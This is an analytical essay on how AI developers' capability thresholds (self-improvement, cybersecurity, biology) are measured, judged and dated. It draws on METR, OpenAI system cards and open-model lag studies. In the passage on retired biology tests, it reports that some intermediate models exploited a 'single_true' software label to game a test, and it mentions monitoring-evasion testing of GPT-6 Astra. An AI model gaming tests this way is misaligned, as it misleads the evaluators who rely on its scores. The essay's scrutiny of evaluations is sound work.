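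METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under the three-outcome rule that testers use for scores, this result is clearly below a line at 5 but undecided for a line at 2, because the interval includes 2. The interval does not account for disagreements about method, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

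The estimate also depends on whose models are counted, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's clause refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean its own models or the whole field. The central estimate is just short of double for Anthropic alone and well short for all developers.

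METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated them by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. This avoids some of the distortion from release dates. If two models 10 points apart reach employees 120 days apart, progress is about 30 points a year. If Anthropic then holds the second model back 30 days longer than the first, their releases are 150 days apart, and progress measured by release date is only about 24 points a year.

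The unreleased models also helped to answer whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once, at Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and no other change of pace. That reading is hard to maintain once the internal models are included, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A combination of a jump and faster progress still fits. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a lasting increase in slope to 1.63 times the earlier one (less than a doubling), matches the data quite well.

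When estimates are this uncertain, saying only whether the speedup has reached a factor of 2 can mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

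METR's findings are hard to check. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR listed what it could not describe, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. It had not tried the unreleased models, and Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

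Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and they consist of tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how well the scores reflect ability at messier work. The earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like acceleration.

### Attributing the speed-up

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that one of the main alternatives, faster growth in training compute, was not the explanation. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". If so, most of the acceleration comes from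 people working faster with AI, which Anthropic's clause also covers.

METR's estimates show that Anthropic's distance from the line depends heavily on the rate it would "expect" without AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would be about 1.18 times the old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and current progress is only 1.6 times that. At the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old trend to be double the rate without AI. So Anthropic is almost at the line if it extends the old trend to find its baseline, but some way below it if it recalculates what its staff could now do without AI.

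nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times. If AI agents caused Anthropic's, it is odd that it looks so much like the one OpenAI had without them. Anthropic may simply have reached large-scale training for reasoning a year or so later.

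This explanation is a serious alternative for late 2025, where METR also suspects other causes. It is less clear that it explains why the fast pace has continued. METR's reasons for crediting AI with that are redacted, so outsiders cannot properly weigh the two accounts. If nostalgebraist is right, it also matters which company's record sets the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic now improves only somewhat faster than OpenAI did after its 2024 speed-up, so its pace would be far from double if OpenAI's were the baseline.

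The clause requires only that Anthropic find it "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so METR's explanation can still count even if a rival one is equally good. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. A gain from AI that improves its own successors might meet this requirement, but a one-time gain from a new training method would not. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, gave a personal view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

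METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats the line as an early warning, so crossing it would not by itself mean that disaster was close. The evaluators thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed it, but they agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### Attaching a rate to a model

A company usually announces a verdict on each model separately, but the speed of progress has to be measured across a series of models. Anthropic's judgement in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the research threshold is an example of this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the judgement, partly because METR had published its estimate of 1.9 only a few days before.

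METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 separately and recorded its observations on 23 September, before finishing its wider investigation. It found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results testers can verify. METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance in a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That bears on whether AI could replace Anthropic's staff, but a company can double its pace of progress with models that still need people working with them.

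In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) divided the question of speed into two that are better suited to a single model: whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether using the finished model would dramatically accelerate research from then on. The speed of recent progress is direct evidence only on the first question. The second requires a forecast, which a developer can check against the scores of later models only after those models exist. METR did not intend the evaluation as a check on compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

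Evaluations of single models can also miss an acceleration that has already happened. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". How reassuring this is depends on which trend METR means. At the pace since October 2025, an on-trend model released four months after its predecessor would gain nearly 10 points on Anthropic's index, compared with about 5 at the earlier pace. It would look unremarkable beside the models just before it, even though progress was almost twice as fast as before.

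## Judging a developer's statement that a line was or was not crossed

Most of what the public learns about a crossing comes from the company that made the model, usually in a system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a new model. A card may describe dozens of tests, but the verdict is often a single sentence. An outside reader can examine that sentence with five questions:

- Which wording of the threshold did the developer apply?
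- Which tests counted towards the verdict?
- What result would have changed it?
- Who made the decision?
- Who outside the company checked it?

OpenAI's system cards are good examples to apply these questions to. The company judges its leading models in the same three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with a High and a Critical threshold.

### Which wording applied

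OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

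These definitions appear to have stayed in force until at least September 2026. That month, OpenAI declared its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. It linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework it was applying, and the two conditions it quoted match the 2025 text. The evidence is weaker for the self-improvement verdict in November, because the determination quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* names the High threshold without repeating its definition.

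OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, so readers need to know which document a verdict refers to. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to company policy pages, logged an edit to that framework's page on 11 August, four days after OpenAI first warned that its Astra model might be Critical. The edit only swapped one promoted article for another. Independent records like this let outsiders check whether a policy has been reworded without relying on the company to announce it.

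A developer's summary of a threshold can be looser than the threshold itself. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems", and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person's help once a day might fit the summary but would not meet the first condition for Critical.

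Even the full wording leaves room for judgement, because the framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened". In OpenAI's own trials, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both, while experts supervised for safety but could not contribute ideas. The security company Irregular, using its own tests, saw successful attacks on several kinds of product but none on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but another company could have reported from the same results that the model was still short of Critical.

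### "Crossed" and "treated as crossed"

A developer that says a model meets a threshold is claiming to have shown that the model has the ability. The claim is weaker if the developer says it is treating the model as if it meets the threshold, because this means only that it could not rule the ability out or preferred not to take the chance. OpenAI made the weaker claim in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out. The table gives the main verdicts since then.

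| Date in 2026 | Model | Category | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 family | Cybersecurity, biology | Treated as High |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 family | Self-improvement | Below High |
| 7 August | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September | Astra | Cybersecurity | Meets Critical |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Biology | Treated as High |
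| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Self-improvement | Below High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Self-improvement | Meets High |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Self-improvement | Below High |

A finding that a model may have crossed a line can trigger the same safeguards as confirmation that it did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology or cybersecurity calls for tighter security and, before public release, protection against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating, so it had to work out much of that response while still unsure whether Astra had reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI published its warning the day after concluding that it could not rule Critical out. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use inside the company, and paused internal work that did not comply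 with the new rules. The confirmation came 25 days after the warning. Waiting for it would have left the model less protected during those weeks, even though the model's abilities were the same throughout.

In a history of AI progress, a sound rule-in shows that the ability existed by a certain date, while a precautionary verdict shows only that the developer's tests could no longer rule it out. The model may have crossed the line, or the first real crossing may come several models later. If the developer had properly ruled out the ability in earlier models, the true date lies between its first precautionary verdict and its first rule-in.

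Mixing precautionary and confirmed dates can badly distort the apparent speed of progress. By precautionary dates alone, OpenAI's models took about six months to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity, from February to August. Pairing the precautionary date for High with the confirmed date for Critical gives nearly seven months. But if GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, and the GPT-5.6 models were the first to reach it, in July, the gap between reaching High and the confirmed Critical verdict was less than two months.

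People repeating a verdict also tend to lose the distinction between treating a model as High as a precaution and finding that it crossed the threshold. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. A month later, in its warning about Astra, it wrote that it had "assessed" the same model at the High threshold. A reader who saw only the later statement could easily mistake July for the date of a confirmed crossing. The GPT-6 Astra card has a similar slip in its summary of the verdicts, which states that Astra "reaches" High in biology, while the section with the test results concludes that OpenAI should treat it as High as a precaution. The more detailed passage is the better source for anyone compiling dates.

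Journalists can distinguish in a few words between a developer confirming a classification and being unable to rule it out. For example, Fast Company Middle East reported that in September OpenAI had confirmed a classification it could not rule out three weeks earlier.

Some precautionary verdicts may never lead to a crossing date. In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology as a precaution, almost fourteen months after it began doing so. The company notes that laboratory studies of how much the models help people could change that conclusion. But once a developer has paid for the safeguards, it has less reason to fund a slow, expensive study that might only confirm it needs them.

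The date given for a confirmed crossing can also be wrong. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. An internal model may have met it earlier, so if OpenAI's verdict is right, 17 November is the latest possible date for the company's first crossing.

### Which tests counted

The GPT-6 Astra card gives a line for each biology test. OpenAI calls these lines indicative thresholds, because a score above one is evidence for a High rating but doesn't settle it. Three lines come from the 80th percentile of expert scores. The line for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, comes from the experts' most common answers.

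| Test of laboratory knowledge | Line | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the line. Two are above it however the company handles refusals, and one is below it either way. Whether the tacit-knowledge result is above the line depends entirely on how refusals are handled. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises the total to 54. If there were exactly 16 such responses, leaving them out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. SecureBio, the nonprofit that independently tested Astra's biology skills, leaves refusals out of its scores.

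Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on what the model knows. If the model still scores below the line, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. A score above the line doesn't establish that it has the ability, because the model may have refused questions it could not have answered. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's true ability could be on either side of the line, which supports treating the model as High but doesn't show that it is.

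OpenAI could have replaced the 27-point range with a single score by running the tacit-knowledge questions on the version of Astra trained not to refuse, which it used for its Critical-level biology tests.

The verdict also depends on how the company combines the tests. OpenAI thinks the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be close to saturation, and is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra would be above the line on one test and below it on the other. In its account of the results, OpenAI reports three passes out of four and then states its conclusion, without explaining whether one pass out of two would be enough. The rating would probably have stayed the same, because the company had treated earlier models as High and had found no reason to stop. But if almost any combination of scores would lead to the same rating, readers can learn little from the scores about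 why the company gave it.

OpenAI handled the Critical biology tests better. It replaced two of its three old tests with three new ones, but still reported Astra's scores on the two it was retiring. Astra was below the line on all six, so changing the tests did not affect the verdict. Its closest result was 0.528 against a line of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529.

The card also explains what was wrong with the retired tests, which readers could not have learned from the scores alone. In one test, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of its models had worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test software contained "single_true".

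OpenAI set the new lines after consulting 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary, expects to revise them, and admits that choosing a line was difficult for three of the four tests. A low score on these tests is therefore useful evidence, but a later model that barely crosses one of the lines should not count as Critical for that reason alone.

Scores can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after issuing the card because it had configured the tests wrongly. It also warns that a new card may show scores for later versions of older models, and generally advises against comparing results across cards. To compare two models, readers should use figures from the same card and note its date.

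### What result would have changed the verdict

To test self-improvement, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. In its written account, OpenAI says this is below the indicative threshold for High but does not give the threshold's value.

Without knowing where the line was, a reader can't tell whether Astra just missed High or was a long way from it. If the line was 80%, one more bug would have put Astra above it. At 85%, it would have needed three more, and at 90%, five more.

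Chance matters more on a test this small. The 95% interval for a score of 32 out of 41 is about 63% to 88%. If the line was between Astra's score and 88%, the result was undecided under the three-outcome rule, and OpenAI had not shown that Astra was below the line. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology when the result was uncertain, but in self-improvement it went by the score and reported that the model did not reach High. The company may have good reasons for setting the burden of proof differently in the two categories, but it should state them, because an undecided result leads to opposite verdicts.

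In the card's four other tests of self-improvement, Astra wrote fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, sped up the training of a small language model, improved existing models, and entered machine-learning competitions. The card compares these results with earlier models or human solutions, but relates only the debugging result to a threshold for High. Readers could reasonably guess that debugging decided the verdict.

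Like Anthropic's CoBench, the debugging test covers only one part of a researcher's work. OpenAI argues that debugging is an early indicator because many bugs require a model to search through a lot of information but can be fixed without new infrastructure. If that is right, failing the test is more informative than passing it.

Ten and a half weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests the company used to assess High from those it ran for information. This helps outsiders because a developer can't later dismiss a bad assessment result as background, or count a good background result towards the assessment, without contradicting its own card. To judge the rating, a reader would need the score and the line for each test in the first group, and the date OpenAI fixed the line.

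The same card rates GPT-6.2 Sol below High for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models have identical ratings in the other categories, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. The different self-improvement verdicts show that OpenAI doesn't simply give every new release the same rating, and they could also help show what the line measures. The verdicts are easy to defend if Sol missed the line by a wide margin on every test that counted. But if the two models' scores differed by only a few bugs, a different set of bugs could have put them on the same side.

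For cybersecurity, the GPT-6 Astra card gives scores on several benchmarks but no score at which a model becomes Critical. Astra got the maximum on one benchmark even at the lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old, published flaws inflated the result. The company reran the test with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. OpenAI seems to have relied more on the expert trials, which makes sense because they were closer to what the threshold describes. But it gives no rule for how many systems a model must break into, or how quickly. Readers therefore can't work out what weaker result would have kept Astra at High, although they can judge whether the evidence is impressive.

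### When a survey replaces the tests

Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it relied on the survey of 16 employees to conclude in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Even if all 16 had answered that the model could not do the job, the 95% interval for the share of similar employees who think it could would extend to about 19%. Such disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because a researcher who believes that a model can replace a junior colleague may be wrong or may have found a better way to use it. A survey can serve as a frozen test only if the developer decides beforehand who will answer, what exactly they will judge, and how many positive answers will count as crossing the line.

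METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's risk report, including some material the company had not published, and released its findings in May. It found that Anthropic had miscounted the survey by recording a missing response as a negative one. The survey covered only 16 people, so one response changes the result by about six percentage points. The mistake also made the model look slightly less capable, which favored the report's conclusion. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, as well as evidence that would show progress earlier.

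METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one.

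So the verdict was probably right, but in February readers had no adequate reason to believe it. The lack of public reports is informative when thousands of people outside the company have used a model for months, but not on the day of a model's release or when only employees can use it. A developer that relies on later experience to confirm its verdicts will eventually release a model it was wrong about.

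Anthropic responded constructively to criticism by planning to revise the report. However, the company had already released the model, so the revision could improve the record but not affect the original decision.

### Who decided and who checked

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. For GPT-6 Astra, both relied on a confidential safeguards report, which the system card summarizes publicly. The people who judge whether the model is safe enough to release therefore work for the company that will earn money from releasing it.

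*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critic's 2026 post, objects to this arrangement. It points out that self-improvement was the only category without outside evaluators in the card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. The same was true of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio tested its biology skills and Irregular tested its hacking skills, but OpenAI reported only its own tests of self-improvement. OpenAI also has the most direct interest in this category, because a model that speeds up research is valuable to the company before anyone else uses it.

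The critic also argues that nobody could apply the Critical threshold for self-improvement consistently. One route to Critical requires progress at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months, but OpenAI has not defined the size of a generation of progress, how to compare releases, or how many months "several" means. The critic warns that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold takes effect, which fits a reading of roughly seven months, since that would produce 35 months of progress. A three-month reading would produce only 15. This vagueness is one reason the critic proposed the two-month time horizon instead.

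METR's review supports a broader complaint that developers' reports often fail to establish their conclusions. The problem is worst when a developer concludes that a model is below the line, because a developer that wants to release the model has little commercial reason to improve weak tests.

A developer's admission that a line was crossed is more credible than a denial, because it usually commits the developer to expensive safeguards. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement rather than dodging the question, although he doubts that the extra monitoring would be enough if it mattered most. An admission's credibility is limited, however, because it also advertises the model as unusually powerful. A company that sells a model to network defenders, for example, might welcome a Critical rating. An admission deserves more weight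 when the safeguards that follow are expensive and visible to outsiders.

OpenAI's card partly answers the demand for more openness. The company withholds some details of its safeguards and biological attack scenarios because they could help attackers, though it shared the scenarios with selected outsiders for comment. It also had 25 scientific and biosecurity specialists help define the dangers and choose tests. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason for secrecy about biology and unrepaired software flaws. It doesn't explain why the written account omits the debugging line, since knowing that High requires, say, 35 bugs out of 41 would not help anyone attack anything. Nor does specialists' help in choosing a test mean that they checked the verdict the company later draws from it.

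Self-improvement is difficult for outsiders to test without the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Outside testers also need enough time. Britain's AI Security Institute examined how easily GPT-6 Astra might evade monitoring, but it could not finish its tests of the model working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. Developers who list an outside tester in a card should state which question the tester answered, because readers may otherwise assume that the tester endorsed the rating.

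Developers could answer much of this criticism without publishing confidential tasks. Suppose OpenAI had given an outside evaluator the 41 bugs, a line of 35, and a rule for undecided results in July. In September the evaluator could have marked Astra's answers, reported 32 out of 41, and used the rule to determine whether OpenAI should treat the model as High. In November it could have done the same for both GPT-6.2 models. Readers would still have to trust that the bugs OpenAI chose represented research work, but they would know how far each model was from the line and that OpenAI had not moved the line after seeing the scores.

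## What crossing dates say about progress

The speed of progress on an index depends on which models and tests it includes. A frozen threshold on a single test gives simpler facts: when a model first crossed it, how much later other developers' models crossed it, and how much the computing or money needed to cross it has fallen.

### Dating the first crossing

ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test with the 85% competition line, has an unusually full record. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on members of the public, and at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

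A straight line between those two scores passes 50% in about February 2026, but the first verified score above 50% came earlier. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq announced its results on 20 November 2025 and that ARC Prize then verified a score of 54%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the previous record of 45%. Poetiq had written software that makes an existing model refine its answers, rather than training a new model. A model without such software passed 50% in December, when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

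The table gives the latest possible date for a first score above 50% under several sets of conditions. It includes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and a furniture-assembly test that appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Test and conditions | Earlier score | Above 50% no later than | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, any software around the model | 45%, November 2025 | November 2025 (54%) | |
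| ARC-AGI-2, model alone | 3%, May 2025 | December 2025 (52.9%) | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition with limited computing | 24.03%, November 2025 | December 2026 (91.25%) | 91.25%, December 2026 |
| HLE, text-only questions, tools and several copies of the model | | July 2025 (50.7%) | |
| HLE, all questions, tools | 8%, early 2025, without tools | February 2026 (53%) | 74.2%, November 2026 |
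| Furniture assembly | 28%, ten months before the latest score | September 2026 (80%) | 80%, September 2026 |

The 8% HLE score comes from the paper that introduced the test (Phan et al., 2025). xAI reported the 50.7% when it launched Grok 4 Heavy, and Anthropic reported the last two scores, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2. The rise from 8% to 74.2% reflects both better models and the addition of tools such as web search. Opus 4.6 scored about 40% without tools and 53% with them, so in February 2026 whether it passed a 50% threshold depended on whether it could use tools.

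HLE's starting score was also low by design, because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so an equally able model that wasn't used to select the questions would probably have scored a little higher.

If testers allow for chance, a score counts as crossing 50% only when its whole 95% interval is above 50%. ARC-AGI-2's official set has only 120 puzzles, so the intervals are wide. GPT-5.2's 52.9% has an interval of about 44% to 62%, and the interval for Poetiq's 54% also includes 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 69%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 77%, so under this stricter rule the crossing may have come up to three months later than reported. HLE has 2,500 questions, which makes its intervals narrower, and Opus 4.6's 53% on it is clearly above 50%.

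Different testers can also date the same crossing differently. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares ARC Prize's scores with those of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. ARC Prize scored Opus 4.6 at about 69% and GPT-5.5 at 85%, while CAISI, using a different set-up, got 63% and 79%. Both testers would date a 50% crossing to Opus 4.6 or an earlier model, but GPT-5.5 reaches an 85% threshold only in ARC Prize's results.

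### How long others take to catch up

Most measurements of delay concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. When one crosses a threshold, its developer can no longer withdraw the capability or control who uses it.

Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open model was about three months behind closed models on 3 December 2026. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model on an index from Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

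When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew to 93 because 29 days passed without a better open model. A lag grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops, so an estimate made just before a release will be longer than one made just after.

On 16 October, Epoch AI published an estimate that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as reported by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate, which come from a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released on 23 April. Those two models were about 7.4 and 5.8 months old when the estimate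 was published.

Either age could serve as the lag. GLM-5.3 had outscored GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.5, so measuring from the newest closed model it had beaten would give the longer lag. Raschka's rule would give the shorter one, because GPT-5.5 was the first of the two to score at least 160. The rules differ more when closed models improve in large, infrequent steps.

The estimates that open models lag by three months overall and by six or seven months in cybersecurity do not show that they are twice as far behind in hacking. The two estimates use different indexes, and Epoch AI made the cybersecurity estimate before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a later test in which the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out 148 days before Kimi's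 weights, so the lag on those networks was just under five months.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found that one open model could lag closed models by different amounts on different tests. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, but on the simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

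The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the statistical rule for catching up. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, counting an open model as caught up if it did better than the closed one in at least 5% of simulated redraws of the benchmark data. This rule is lenient because an open model counts as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's raised the average to six months.

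*How far behind are open models* measures the delay at fixed score lines instead of using a single index. On 17 tests, it sets a line at roughly every five percentage points and measures the time from when the first closed model passed each line to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several lines on its release in September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 passed them 130 days later. Raschka's index also gives a lag of 130 days for R1.

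Open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may train more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. The private figure could also be too high, because some testers keep questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Closed models may also seem to pass earlier than they should because testers run more of them, which gives them more chances of a lucky first pass.

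All these lags were measured after an open model had caught up. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, and no open model had come close. The lag at that score has already begun, but its length can't be known until an open model reaches 368. An average of only completed lags leaves out those still running, which may turn out to be the longest.

A forecast from June shows the danger of extending a trend in the lag. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated one index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin had also checked 18 separate tests and found a steady lag of just under five months, which was a much better guide.

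### The falling cost of a fixed score

The first model to reach a threshold may be very expensive to run. Testers can keep the threshold score fixed and track the price per task, the hardware required, or the computing power needed to train a model that reaches it.

Poetiq scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $30.57 a puzzle. Three weeks later, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 a puzzle, about a sixteenth of the price. It also cost less than the people in ARC Prize's study, who received $5 a puzzle plus an attendance fee. The cost fell further on the older ARC-AGI-1, but over a longer period. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost of scoring 88% in late 2024 at roughly $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, ARC Prize verified that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, about 1/390 of the earlier cost.

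These figures don't establish a general rate, because Poetiq was trying to set a record, and a team trying to reach 50% as cheaply as possible might have spent far less in November. A fairer series would record the lowest price at which any system had reached 50% by each date. That price can only fall or stay the same, while the record-holder's price may rise.

In the institute's hacking tests, the measured drop in cost depends heavily on which models are compared. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold difference. These figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they exclude tasks where repeated attempts would add to the cost.

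Prices also include profit margins and discounts. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, eleven weeks after Astra's release. It also reports that OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor. If OpenAI had instead cut the predecessor's price by 20%, the cost of crossing a threshold would have fallen without any technical progress. Testers can separate price cuts from technical progress by recording the number of tokens as well as the cost.

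The hardware needed to run a model is a more practical measure for anyone worried about control. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone with such a card could then use those models' abilities without a developer monitoring their use, whatever the developer charged.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, it halves every 4.6 months and falls 36-fold in two years.

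Ho and colleagues estimate how much of the improvement in leading models came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods, because nobody retrains the same model every year to measure the effect of methods directly. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's capability, and a model trained a year later with the same compute scores 7.8 points higher. The better methods are then equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute (10^0.78).

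The estimate depends on how much compute companies used, which they often keep secret. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public compute estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, the error would cancel out, because the method compares models with one another. If the compute estimates are too high mainly for recent models, better methods account for more of the progress and the true rate is above six.

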